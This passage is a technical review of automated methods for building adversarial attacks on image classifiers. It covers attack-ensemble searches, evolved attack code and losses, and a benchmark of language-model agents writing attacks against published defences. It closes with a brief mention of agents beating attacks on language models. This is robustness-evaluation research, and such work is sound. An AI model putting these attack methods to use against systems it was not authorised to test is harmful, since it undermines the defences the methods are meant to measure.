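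The algorithm chooses each parent by tournament selection. It draws two policies at random and takes the one on the better front or, if they share a front, the one with the larger crowding distance. Crossover then cuts two parents at the same place and swaps what follows the cut. If one parent runs MT, CW and PGD and the other runs FGSM, MT and MI, a cut after the first attack produces one child that runs MT, MT and MI and another that runs FGSM, CW and PGD. Mutation makes a small random change, such as raising a step count from 75 to 100.

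CAA mutates each entry as though it were a real number and then rounds it. This suits step counts, because 75 lies between 50 and 100, but it suits the choice of attack less well, because the attacks are numbered arbitrarily and attack 3 is not really between attacks 2 and 4. Sun and colleagues say that NSGA-II, as CAA uses it, handles discrete search spaces poorly and gets stuck in local optima, and the rounding may be one reason.

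### CAA's weighted objective

Mao and colleagues want attacks that are both strong and cheap. Their search minimises

```
L = -(number of images misclassified) + α · (t_1 + ... + t_N)
```

where t_i is the number of steps of attack i and α sets the price of a step. They use α = 0.001 for L-infinity and a hundredth of that for L2, where attacks may take ten times as many steps.

This is a single number, although the paper describes the search as multi-objective. When every policy has one score, the better of any two dominates the other. Apart from ties, each front then contains one policy and the crowding distance has no effect. NSGA-II becomes an ordinary genetic algorithm that keeps the top 20 policies.

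In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang describe CAA differently. They write that it returns a set of non-dominated policies, and they criticise it for making the user choose among them with weights that are hard to set. Mao and colleagues plot such a set in their appendix, but their algorithm scores policies with the weighted sum and picks the winner by that score. The user has to set a weight in either case, but someone who sees the whole set can choose the weight after noticing that B saves 400 steps compared with A for half a point of accuracy.

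The weight that Mao and colleagues chose gives the number of steps very little influence on the score. They scored CIFAR-10 policies on 4,000 training images, where policy A would score −2,000 + 0.9 = −1,999.1 and policy B would score −1,980 + 0.5 = −1,979.5, so A would win easily with the lower score. One extra misclassified image outweighs 1,000 steps. Three gradient attacks can take at most 600 steps between them, so for such policies the number of steps matters only when two policies cause the same number of misclassifications.

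The formula might be meant to use the share of images instead of the number, but that would not fit the results. Ten extra steps would then worsen the score as much as one extra point of robust accuracy. CAA's best policy left 49.18% robust accuracy with 200 steps, while MT alone left 50.12% with 100, so MT alone would have scored better.

The formula also undercounts the computation MT requires. MT repeats its steps for nine target classes, so the 200 steps of the best policy require 9 × 50 + 9 × 25 gradient evaluations for its two MT stages and 125 for CW, or 800 in total. Mao and colleagues report 800 as the policy's complexity, but their objective, as printed, counts 200. The error hardly matters with such a small α, but a user who raised α to get faster attacks would unintentionally favour MT.

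### CAA's comparison of search methods

The CAA search starts with 20 random policies and runs for 40 generations with 10 offspring each, for a total of about 420 evaluations. Mao and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. In their version of reinforcement learning, a small recurrent network proposes policies and learns from their scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model (here a random forest) to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next policy. Random search tries 100 random policies and keeps the best.

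| Search method | Robust accuracy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

NSGA-II found the strongest attack, beating two methods that ran for longer. The comparison with random search is much less informative, because NSGA-II tried about four times as many policies and had about nine times as much time (three days against eight hours, if the eight hours were on one GPU). At the same pace, random search could have tried about 900 policies in three days.

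All three alternatives also did suspiciously badly. MT alone left 50.12%. Reinforcement learning took five GPU-days to find a policy weaker than MT, which was in its own pool of attacks, and Bayesian optimisation barely improved on MT. If random search draws uniformly from CAA's settings, about five of its hundred policies should include MT at full magnitude, yet the best of them was two points weaker than MT alone. The table may therefore mostly reflect how poorly the alternatives were set up for this task.

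A fair test would give every method the same search space and the same amount of computation, repeat each search with several random seeds, and compare the best attack from each search on images that no search had used. Several seeds are needed because the differences between methods are small. When Yao and colleagues ran their search three times on each of 14 models, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.2 points on 11 models but reached 0.53 on one. Mao and colleagues give one figure per method, which does not show how much results vary between runs.

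Yao and colleagues also ran a comparison that meets most of these conditions. They gave random search and a model-based method, the Tree of Parzen Estimators, 100 trials each on the same number of images, and repeated this five times on nine models. The model-based method scored 1.3% better on average and up to 8.0% better on a single model. They scored the attacks on the same images that guided the search, which could inflate either method's results. They conclude that random search is competitive, and point out that it is simpler and easy to run in parallel.

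### Adaptive AutoAttack's search

Yao and colleagues' search space is so much larger than CAA's that trying complete policies at random would waste most of the effort. Adaptive AutoAttack therefore builds an attack policy in stages:

1. Run Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on the network with each possible differentiable stand-in, then with each removable layer taken out. Keep the version that gives the best score for the rest of the search.
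2. Set aside every image that the attacks chosen so far have broken, and draw 100 of the remaining images.
3. Try 64 settings of a single attack on those images.
4. Narrow the 64 down to one, add it to the sequence, and go back to step 2 until the sequence has three attacks.

The first step is exhaustive, which is feasible because there are few places to change. However, it tests changes only with Auto-PGD, so it misses any change that would help only Square Attack or NES.

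Each later step greedily picks the best next attack without reconsidering earlier ones. Removing images that are already broken pushes the search towards attacks that succeed where the earlier ones failed. An attack that breaks 60% of all images is useless as a second choice if the first attack has already broken the same images.

#### Proposing settings

The Tree of Parzen Estimators (TPE), which Bergstra and colleagues introduced in 2011, chooses the 64 settings. It divides the trials so far into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with the rest. It then estimates how common each setting is in the two groups and proposes settings that are much more common among the best.

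Suppose 20 trials are complete and the best 5 form the good group. Auto-PGD was used in 3 of these 5 trials (60%) and 3 of the other 15 (20%), so it is three times as common in the good group. PGD was used in 1 of the 5 and 6 of the 15, so it is half as common in the good group. TPE will tend to propose Auto-PGD next. For a numerical setting such as step size, TPE fits a smooth curve to the values in each group and compares the heights of the curves. The "tree" in its name refers to settings that exist only if another choice has been made, such as the number of queries, which exists only if Square Attack is chosen.

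In one run of 100 trials, TPE proposed Auto-PGD 18 times and NES 7 times. An even split among the eight attacks would have given each about 12. PGD's scores depended heavily on its settings, but Auto-PGD's were stable, which makes Auto-PGD a safe choice when only a few trials are available.

#### Pruning by successive halving

Testing all 64 attacks on the full test set of 10,000 images would mean attacking 640,000 images. Successive halving starts small and spends more only on the promising attacks. In this version, each round keeps the best quarter of the attacks and doubles the number of images:

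| Round | Attacks | Images each | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Total | | | 11,200 |

That is about one fifty-seventh of the work. A sequence of three attacks needs three such rounds of pruning, or 33,600 attacked images.

The first round can discard the best attack by chance. If an attack breaks half of all images, its success rate on 100 random ones has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between attacks. The risk is reduced because all 64 attacks are tested on the same images, so an unusually hard sample affects all of them, and because the best attack only has to finish in the top 16. When Yao and colleagues halved the initial sample to 50 images, average robust accuracy on eight models rose from 9.96% to 10.12%, still below the 12.87% that AutoAttack left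 on the same models.

With so few images, many attacks also tie by breaking the same number of them. The score therefore includes a small cross-entropy term to separate tied attacks. If nothing in the search space can break any of the remaining images, the choice depends only on this term. This is why some discovered sequences end with a weak attack such as FGSM, which does no harm.

Yao and colleagues' search sets a time limit per image, whereas CAA's trades attack strength against computation. An attack that exceeds the limit gets a score of minus infinity, so the search can reject the only attack that works. On an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model, the attack chosen with a limit of one second per image left 63.56% robust accuracy. With a limit of 30 seconds, the search chose NES, which left 17.70%.

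### AutoAE's greedy ensembles

Greedy choices can go wrong, because two attacks may work well together although neither is the best on its own. Liu and colleagues show that for ensembles the loss has a limit. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and step count with the highest value of

```
(increase in success rate) / (number of steps)
```

Suppose one attack breaks 40 of 100 images in 32 steps and another breaks 50 in 378. AutoAE takes the first because it breaks 1.25 images per step, compared with about 0.13 for the second. It adds the second later if the images that only this attack can break justify the extra steps. AutoAE stops when no attack adds anything or when the next one would take the total above 1,000 steps.

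For L-infinity, AutoAE built an ensemble of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for 32 steps, FAB for 63, Auto-PGD with DLR for 160 and MT for 378. It uses no α, so the user doesn't have to choose how heavily to weight each step; the division sets that weight implicitly.

#### The guarantee

AutoAE's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any ensemble from the same pool could achieve with the same number of steps. The proof depends on diminishing returns, or submodularity. Adding an attack to an ensemble never breaks more new images than adding it to a subset of that ensemble, because the full ensemble may already break some of them.

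Let Q* be the best possible success rate with T steps, and call the distance between Q* and the current success rate the gap. Adding the whole of the best ensemble to the current one would close the gap at a cost of at most T steps. By diminishing returns, at least one of its attacks must on its own gain gap/T or more per step. AutoAE picks the attack with the highest gain per step, so adding an attack with t_j steps closes at least a fraction t_j/T of the gap. After m attacks whose steps add up to T,

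```
remaining gap  ≤  Q* · (1 - t_1/T) · ... · (1 - t_m/T)
               ≤  Q* · (1 - 1/m)^m
               <  Q* / e
```

All this assumes that an attack breaks the same images regardless of which other attacks are used with it. This holds in an ensemble because each attack starts from the original image, and Liu and colleagues fix the random seeds to remove any variation. The assumption fails in a series, where an attack that starts from another's output may break images it could not break alone, or miss some that it could. The guarantee therefore does not cover CAA or the mixed wirings of Sun and colleagues.

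The guarantee is also too loose to be of much use for estimating robust accuracy. If the best ensemble could break 50% of images, the guaranteed share would be only 31.6%. The measured robust accuracy could then be 68.4% instead of 50%, while competing attacks usually differ by less than a percentage point. Q* also depends on the pool, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside it.

Because the attacks are independent, Liu and colleagues could run each one in advance at eight step counts on 5,000 images and record which images it broke. AutoAE can then score any ensemble by looking up the results. The five L-infinity attacks require 40 runs in total. A computer could check all 91,390 ways to choose four of those runs, so the greedy rule is optional in this case. Liu and colleagues suggest adding deletions and swaps to help AutoAE escape local optima.

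#### Results on 45 defences

Liu and colleagues built one attack ensemble for L-infinity and one for L2, using adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that ranked only 49th and 14th on their respective leaderboards. They ran these ensembles unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench models. For 44 of them, robust accuracy was as low as or lower than under AutoAttack and, where results existed, CAA. For 29, it was lower than any previously known figure. Building the ensembles took around half as many GPU hours as CAA's search.

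Most of AutoAE's gains are tiny. On the top L-infinity model for CIFAR-10, its ensemble reduced robust accuracy to 66.53%, compared with the best known figure of 66.56%, a difference of three images in 10,000. The largest drops were from 67.68% to 64.40% on an L2 model and from 26.24% to 24.80% on an ImageNet model. AutoAE's consistency is more impressive than the size of its gains, because it did not run a separate search for each model, as CAA did.

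Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble specifically for that top model and report 46.3% robust accuracy, 20 points below every other measurement. This result looks doubtful. The ensemble drew on the same pool of attacks and had the same limit of 1,000 steps. Those attacks had already left robust accuracy at 66.53%, and choosing different step counts for them seems unlikely to break another fifth of the images, so the figure needs an independent check.

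### The memetic algorithm of Sun and colleagues

AutoAE's lookup table doesn't work when attacks start from each other's outputs, because each way of connecting the attacks produces new images. Sun and colleagues search over these connections, so they need an algorithm that runs each candidate. They use NSGA-II, with robust accuracy and running time as separate objectives, and add local search.

The population has 40 policies and evolves for 20 generations. In each generation, after the usual crossover, mutation and selection, the algorithm runs a local search on a policy from the first front, making small changes to one kind of setting at a time. For example, a sequence of three attacks has five neighbours with a different wiring and 20 that differ in a loss function. If a neighbour is better, it replaces the original. Crossover makes large jumps between good policies, and local search then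 tests small changes that mutation might take many generations to find.

To limit computation, Sun and colleagues score policies on only 36 images. They compute the model's cross-entropy loss on every training image, sort the images by loss, and take 36 at even intervals. The sample runs from images the model classifies confidently to ones it nearly misclassifies. A random sample this small might contain mostly easy or mostly hard images, on which all attacks would score alike.

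Even with a good sample, one image changes robust accuracy by 2.8 points, so many policies will tie, and the search then chooses between them by running time. A second stage corrects for this by testing three policies of different lengths on the full training data. It then runs another local search on the best one, changing first the wiring and then the losses, length and attacks.

On eight CIFAR-10 models with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, the resulting attacks matched AutoAttack on four and were stronger on the other four. Three of those four improvements amount to one to three images out of the 500 tested. On the fourth model, which uses a regularisation defence, robust accuracy fell from 6.0% under AutoAttack to 1.8%. The attacks ran 5 to 12 times faster than AutoAttack on seven of the eight models. For L2, the search produced stronger attacks than AutoAttack on every model except the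 one with the regularisation defence, where robust accuracy was 23.4%, compared with 20.6% under AutoAttack. Its improvements included a drop in robust accuracy from 50.4% to 43.4% on one model.

Sun and colleagues also reran CAA, and its attacks were weaker than theirs on nearly every model. This doesn't show that local search caused the improvement, because the two methods also differ in search space, starting population and choice of images. The exact numbers also call for some caution, because two tables in the paper give different results for the same method and model, such as 23.4% and 25.8% for the L2 regularisation model.

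Their rerun does provide evidence that CAA's search often stops short of the best policy. On 14 of 20 combinations of model and norm, a CAA policy found on another model was stronger than the one CAA found for the model under test. The gap was 7.6 points on one CIFAR-10 model (36.4% against 44.0%). Each time, the transferred policy was in the search space, but the dedicated search did not find it. Adding a few policies that worked on other models to the starting population would remedy this with little extra compute.

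### Tuning a minimum-norm attack with HO-FMN

All the objectives so far count the images that fool the model at a fixed budget. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) instead tunes an attack according to the size of the changes it needs to fool the model. It starts from the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which looks for the smallest such change. At each step, FMN shrinks the ball of permitted changes by a percentage, initially 5%, if the current image fools the model, and expands it by the same percentage if not. It then takes a gradient step and projects the result into the ball.

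Mura and colleagues make the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule interchangeable. For each combination, Bayesian optimisation tunes the numerical settings, such as the step size and momentum. The objective is the median size of the change across a set of validation images, which is the distance at which half of them become adversarial. A few images that need very large changes would distort the mean but have little effect on the median.

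The optimisation begins with some random trials and fits a Gaussian process to them. For any untried settings, this model predicts the median change, with an uncertainty. The next trial uses the settings with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far. Suppose the best median is 8.0/255. One candidate has a predicted median of 7.9/255 with a standard deviation of 0.1/255, and another has 8.2/255 with a standard deviation of 1.0/255. The expected improvements are about 0.11/255 and 0.31/255, so the search tries the second, although its prediction is worse. HO-FMN uses a version of this rule that allows for measurement noise.

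The median is a finer measure than a count, because two attacks can break the same number of images at 8/255 even if one needs smaller changes. A minimum-norm attack also yields robust accuracy at every budget from a single run, because it records the smallest change it found for each image. Mura and colleagues report that their tuned attack found smaller changes on 12 robust models without further manual adjustment.

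However, the median distance may not be the one that matters to the user. The top CIFAR-10 model in AutoAE's tests still classifies about two thirds of images correctly at 8/255, so its median lies beyond that budget. Settings that are best for the median could be slightly worse at 8/255. Someone who wants a single leaderboard figure could instead use the success rate at that budget as the objective, but would lose the finer measure.

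### Choosing a method for a given budget

The methods differ greatly in how many images they attack during a search. These totals follow from the settings in the papers:

| Method | Candidates scored | Images each | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | about 420 | 4,000 | about 1,680,000 |
| AutoAE (L-infinity) | 40 | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Adaptive AutoAttack, three attacks | 192 | 100 to 400 | 33,600 |
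| Memetic algorithm, before local search | 840 | 36 | about 30,000 |

The comparison is rough, because attacking one image can take a single gradient evaluation or thousands. But it shows that most of the savings come from using fewer images, which any of the search algorithms could do. For example, CAA could prune its candidates by successive halving without changing anything else.

Someone who can't run a search can use AutoAE's published ensemble unchanged. The results on 45 models support this for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers. The ensemble would be a poor choice on its own against an unfamiliar defence, because all five attacks in its L-infinity pool use gradients, and gradient masking could make them all fail.

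If there is enough computation for a few hundred small trials, Adaptive AutoAttack is the better choice for an unfamiliar defence, mainly because its search space includes remedies for masked gradients. The case for TPE itself is weaker, because it beat random search by a modest margin with the same number of trials. A user with many GPUs might do as well by running random trials on all of them at once.

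For a small pool of attacks that will run as an ensemble, few methods improve on recording each attack's results once and combining them afterwards. An evolutionary search makes more sense when one attack's output is the next one's input, since every candidate then needs its own run, or when the user wants to see the range of trade-offs between strength and speed. Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process suits a single attack with a few continuous settings, where each trial takes a lot of compute and nearby settings give similar results.

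## Searching for new attack code

All the searches described so far choose among existing attacks. To find a new one, a program has to assemble an algorithm from smaller building blocks, such as additions and multiplications. Almost every random combination of these operations is useless, so researchers fix most of the attack in advance and search for the missing piece. The search can therefore produce new code that contains only familiar ideas.

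### AutoDA's random programs

In *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021) built AutoDA for an attacker who sees only the model's predicted class, not its scores or gradients. They chose this decision-based setting because existing attacks for it relied heavily on heuristics and left more room for improvement than gradient attacks did.

AutoDA keeps the outline of the Boundary attack, a hand-written method from 2018 that starts from an image the model already gets wrong:

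1. Add larger and larger random noise to the original image until the model misclassifies it.
2. Propose a new image, based on the current one and the original.
3. Keep the proposal if it still fools the model and is closer to the original in L2 distance.
4. Shrink the step size if few recent proposals fooled the model, enlarge it if many did, and return to step 2.

The search fills in only step 2, a function named generate(). Its inputs are the original image x_0, the current image x, a random noise image n and a step-size setting s. A candidate program is a list of at most 20 operations, with no loops or branches, drawn from these ten:

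| Works on | Operations |
|---|---|
| Two numbers | add, subtract, multiply, divide |
| Two images | add, subtract, dot product |
| An image and a number | multiply, divide |
| One image | L2 length |

The Boundary attack's own function takes exactly 20 operations in this language, so the search space includes it.

AutoDA generates programs at random, with two priors that make good ones more likely. The generator is biased toward programs with few unused operations, and it starts each program with three operations that many existing attacks share: the difference between the original and the current image, its length, and its direction. Two quick filters then remove unpromising programs. One rejects any program that doesn't use all its inputs. The other runs the program on ten inputs and rejects it if any proposal lands farther from the original than the current image.

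Fu and colleagues ran the search 50 times, for about two hours each on one GPU, and generated about 125 billion programs. The first filter rejected 45.475% of them and the second 54.497%. The remaining 0.028%, or about 35 million programs, attacked a small, fast network that only tells airplanes from cars. Each program ran for 100 steps on one image, and the best in every batch of 150 then ran for 10,000 steps on ten fixed images. The score was the final distance from the original image divided by the starting distance. The batch winners used nearly nine tenths of the queries, although they were less than 1% of the programs tested.

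### What the winning programs compute

The best program has only ten operations. Let d be the distance from the current image to the original, u the direction towards the original (with length one), and m the noise multiplied by s. The program then simplifies to

```
x' = x + d · ( (u·m) u  -  m  +  ||m||² u )
```

The first two terms inside the brackets are the negated noise with its component along u removed. They move the image in a random direction perpendicular to the line between it and the original. The last term moves it towards the original. By Pythagoras, the new distance is at most d times the square root of 1 − ||m||² + ||m||⁴, so the proposal is closer whenever ||m|| is between 0 and 1.

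A CIFAR-10 noise image has 3,072 random values and a length of about 55. With s = 0.01, ||m|| is about 0.55 and each proposal is about 11% closer than the current image. An ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same s gives an ||m|| of about 3.9 and the proposals land much farther away. Fu and colleagues found that their programs failed the distance test on ImageNet, and reduced the starting value of s to 0.001.

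The second-best program uses 13 operations but simplifies to nearly the same formula. It multiplies the terms in u by 1 + 1/||x||, which changes them by about 4% for a typical CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The length of x depends on the image's brightness, which has no obvious bearing on the attack. This factor looks like an accident that remained because it did too little harm to the program's score.

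The Boundary attack also combines a sideways step with a step towards the original, so most of what AutoDA found was already known. The link between the two steps may be new. The Boundary attack sets the size of each step separately, whereas in AutoDA's program the forward step is the square of the total noise length, and one setting controls both.

Fu and colleagues noticed that their programs share a sequence of operations with the Boundary attack, and they take this as a sign that the existing heuristics are reasonable. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search setup favoured such programs. The generator supplied the direction towards the original in advance, and the distance filter rejected programs whose proposals moved away from it. Only the sideways step and the link had to be found by the search itself.

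The programs nevertheless worked well on models much larger than the one used in the search. Fu and colleagues tested them on three CIFAR-10 models and one ImageNet model, with 1,000 images from each dataset, against the Boundary attack, the Evolutionary attack and Sign-OPT. On CIFAR-10, an attack succeeded if it got within an L2 distance of 1.0. Below 5,000 queries, both programs beat all three rivals by a wide margin. With more queries they stayed ahead of the Boundary and Evolutionary attacks, but Sign-OPT overtook them slightly on the adversarially trained models and on ImageNet. These are the success rates after 20,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 model with L-infinity adversarial training:

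| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 60.3% |
| AutoDA, best program | 57.4% |
| AutoDA, second-best program | 57.0% |
| Evolutionary attack | 49.4% |
| Boundary attack | 43.1% |

The two attacks that AutoDA consistently beat follow the same random-walk outline as its own programs. Sign-OPT instead optimises without gradients, and AutoDA could not have found it because its search was limited to that outline.

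### L-AutoDA's language model

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept AutoDA's outline but replaced its random generator with a language model, GPT-3.5, which writes generate() as ordinary code. For crossover, it receives two existing programs and instructions to produce a better one. For mutation, it makes a small change to one program.

The search ran for 20 generations of 10 programs, or about 200 programs compared with AutoDA's 125 billion. The fitness of a program was the mean L2 distance between the altered and original images on eight CIFAR-10 pictures, after at most 8,000 queries each. Guo and colleagues then compared the final program with the Boundary attack and HopSkipJump, a stronger-reputed attack that estimates gradients from the model's decisions. They used 1,000 images and counted an attack as successful if it got within a distance of 0.5:

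| Queries | Measure | L-AutoDA | Boundary | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Mean distance | 1.52 | 1.91 | 2.05 |
| | Success rate | 0.0% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| 5,000 | Mean distance | 0.62 | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| | Success rate | 0.5% | 26.2% | 16.1% |
| 10,000 | Mean distance | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| | Success rate | 80.3% | 65.5% | 24.6% |

L-AutoDA has the lowest mean distance throughout, yet at 5,000 queries it has almost no successes. Its distances vary little between images, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so nearly every image is still just above the limit of 0.5. The Boundary attack's distances vary much more, and it has already succeeded on a quarter of the images, though others are still far above the limit. That makes it the better choice for anyone limited to 5,000 queries. L-AutoDA has so few successes at this stage partly because the fitness function measured the distance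 only at the end of a run of up to 8,000 queries, so a program gained nothing by succeeding early.

The final program computes

```
v  = x_0 - x
c  = the larger of ||v|| and ||n||
x' = x + s (v + v/c) + s (n + s n/c)
```

On CIFAR-10, the noise length is about 55, which is also roughly the greatest possible distance between two images with pixel values from 0 to 1. So c is nearly always about 55, and dividing by it makes the two extra terms very small. The first changes the step towards the original by about 2%, and the second changes the noise by even less. The result is close to x + s(v + n), a small step towards the original plus random noise.

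This program is simpler than the Boundary attack because it has no step that makes the noise perpendicular to the direction of the original. It also lacks the guarantee that AutoDA's formula provides. At a distance of 1 from the original, the average squared distance shrinks only if s is below about 0.0007, so the program depends on the surrounding outline to keep s small and discard bad proposals.

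People supplied the outline and the rule for adjusting s, although Guo and colleagues say that the language model produced the program entirely from scratch. The prompt also listed the inputs and some suggested operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, dot products and L2 norms), which are the same kinds of operation as in AutoDA. GPT-3.5's training data may also have included descriptions of the Boundary attack. AutoDA's generator had no such exposure, so a familiar idea in its output is better evidence of rediscovery than the same idea in a language model's code.

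The comparison also leaves out AutoDA, so it does not show whether a language model searches better than random generation. A direct test would give both methods the same classifier and the same number of queries. According to their published settings, L-AutoDA's search used at most about 13 million queries and AutoDA's used about 25 billion, although AutoDA queried a far smaller network. If L-AutoDA could match AutoDA's results on the same classifier with far fewer queries, it would be a considerably more efficient search, whether or not the winning program contained a new idea.

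### DACES and the value of tuning

DACES, a 2026 decision-based attack, has hand-written code and automatically chosen settings. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos adapted it from the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES), a standard method for optimising many continuous values without gradients.

In each generation, CMA-ES draws candidate changes to the image, usually 23 here, from a Gaussian distribution. It ranks them, moves the distribution's mean towards the better half and adjusts the distribution's spread. In its full form, it would track how every pair of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture varies together. DACES tracks each value's spread separately, and its better version searches over a 16 × 16 grid of coloured blocks, enlarged to cover the picture.

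Candidates are hard to rank when the model returns only a class, because a cloud of candidates entirely on one side of the decision boundary doesn't show where the other side is. DACES therefore centres the cloud on the original image and widens it in every generation until a candidate fools the model. To save queries, it first classifies only the candidate closest to the original, then the six or so that matter most for the next cloud, and then all of them once most of those six have crossed back over the boundary. This allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries.

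An automated configuration tool chose the population size, learning rates and other settings. Like the pruning in Adaptive AutoAttack, it tested many configurations on small budgets and gave only the promising ones the full 30,000 queries. Its objective was the area under the curve of distance against queries, which, unlike L-AutoDA's fitness, rewarded early progress as well as the final result.

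Duwe and colleagues ran DACES for 30,000 queries per image and compared it with HopSkipJump, the Curvature-aware Geometric Black-box Attack (CGBA), Triangle Attack and an earlier attack based on a simplified CMA-ES. DACES fooled the model on 100% of the test images, but this counts altered images at any distance from the original, so it is not comparable with the success rates above. On seven ImageNet networks, DACES had the lowest (best) average area under the curve, about 21% below HopSkipJump's. Duwe and colleagues also claim the best average on CIFAR-100, but DACES is third in their own results, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump.

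Automated tuning improved DACES modestly. With a software library's settings instead of the tuned ones, DACES did worse up to about 10,000 queries and about equally well after that. The largest improvement came from a rule, devised by people, that avoids classifying the whole population in every generation. Without this rule, DACES did worse over nearly all query budgets.

Duwe and colleagues also measured how much DACES adds to existing attacks, which is a useful test for any searched attack. They considered a hypothetical ensemble that uses whichever attack finds the smallest change for each image. On ImageNet, the average change was 2.26 with the four older attacks and 1.44 with DACES included. The older ensemble's average is therefore 57% larger, but much of this gap comes from one adversarially trained network, and without that network the difference is about 23%. DACES still finds changes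 that the other four miss. How new an attack's code is doesn't determine how much it adds by this measure.

### Evolving the loss

For an attacker with gradients, the loss is the obvious part to rewrite, since it often matters more than the optimiser. The tool of Yao and colleagues chooses the loss from five formulas and their variants. In *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, Xia, Li and Li (2021) used search to construct the formula itself, adapting AutoLoss-Zero, an earlier tool that searches for losses for training networks.

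AutoLoss-AR represents each candidate loss formula as a tree. The leaves are the constants 0 and 1, the logits and a vector that marks the correct class with a 1. Each branch point is one of twelve operations, including addition, multiplication, exponentials, logarithms, maximum and softmax. Genetic programming, an evolutionary search for expressions, recombines and mutates the trees. The search runs for 50 generations of 100 formulas, so it scores around 5,000 formulas at most. A formula's score is the share of 1,000 images on which ten steps of PGD fool the model when using the formula as the loss. A formula that produces invalid numbers scores zero.

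Xia and colleagues searched for loss formulas on ten adversarially trained models, then ran the best ones with 100 steps of PGD on the full test sets. Robust accuracy was 0.2 to 1.6 points lower than with the best of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, with the largest drop from 56.37% to 54.76%. But on one model, only 9 of 15 separate runs found a formula better than the best handmade loss.

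They also simplified five of the formulas and tried them on seven models that the search had not used, where the gain was 0.8 to 2.4 points. That is good evidence that the formulas capture something general, and it makes them cheap to reuse. The first of the five adds up the following over all classes:

```
exp( 10 · probability of the class / highest probability )
```

This formula is closely related to the margin loss, though it looks very different. Dividing one softmax probability by another gives e^(difference between their logits), so the formula depends only on how far each class's logit lies below the highest. While the model is still right, the highest logit belongs to the correct class, and the attack raises the loss by closing the gap to the others. If only the runner-up counted, the formula would be an increasing function of the margin loss. L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of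 each slope, so it would then take the same steps with either loss.

The formula differs from the margin loss in how it treats the other classes. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it pulls on the runner-up's logit about 84 times as strongly as on the third class's, and the attack behaves almost as it would with the margin loss. If two rival classes have nearly equal probabilities, the formula pulls on both. It therefore combines the margin loss with a soft choice between target classes. Both parts are familiar, although this combination may be new.

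The formula also leaves out the correct label. Once the image crosses the decision boundary, a wrong class has the highest logit, so raising the loss can increase the correct class's logit again. An attack that uses this formula should therefore save any successful adversarial image as soon as it finds one.

### Agents that write attacks on published defences

Each of these searches fills in one part of an attack that people designed. To break an unfamiliar defence, someone also has to read the code, get it running, work out what hides the gradient and write an attack that gets around it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this process could not be automated. Language-model agents offer a new way to try automating it, because they can read papers and write and run code.

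*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents on 75 defences, of which 51 are real implementations from published research and 24 are clean versions written for a self-study course. The search for real implementations began with more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code, most of which would no longer run. The agent receives the defence's code, a working way to run the model, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and it may also see the paper. It must return altered images within the limit, which is an L-infinity distance of 8/255, or 0.3 for handwritten digits.

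A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half of its accuracy on clean images. This is a much coarser measure than the one used to compare searched ensembles of known attacks, which differ by fractions of a percentage point. Even a perfect agent might not reach a 100% success rate, because a defence cannot count as broken if no attack works on more than half of the images it classifies correctly.

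General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then wrote an agent that works through four fixed steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in the first version of the benchmark, it got this far on the 51 real defences:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
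| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Break the defence with PGD | 11 |

Some failures were in ordinary software work. The agent failed on 20 defences at the first step, before attacking anything. None of the models tested could attack any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version does not contain.

The later failures have more to do with devising new methods. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient did not point towards adversarial examples. In this final stage, the agent never found the right fix for defences that obscured their gradients, although remedies such as BPDA had been public since 2018.

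In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, report higher scores:

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models are almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences. Performance on tidy teaching code is therefore a poor predictor of performance on research code. These results date from mid-2025, and agents have become much better at programming since then. Because so many of the failures came from trouble getting old code to run, the scores probably understate what current agents could do.

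A high score on this benchmark would not require a new idea either, because the four steps lead to FGSM and PGD. An unoriginal attack is just as useful for testing defences, because a lower robust accuracy is a better measurement whichever attack produces it. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied without any new technique. In attacks on language models, where judging success raises problems of its own, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents beat more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining and tuning them, and that new ideas were rare.

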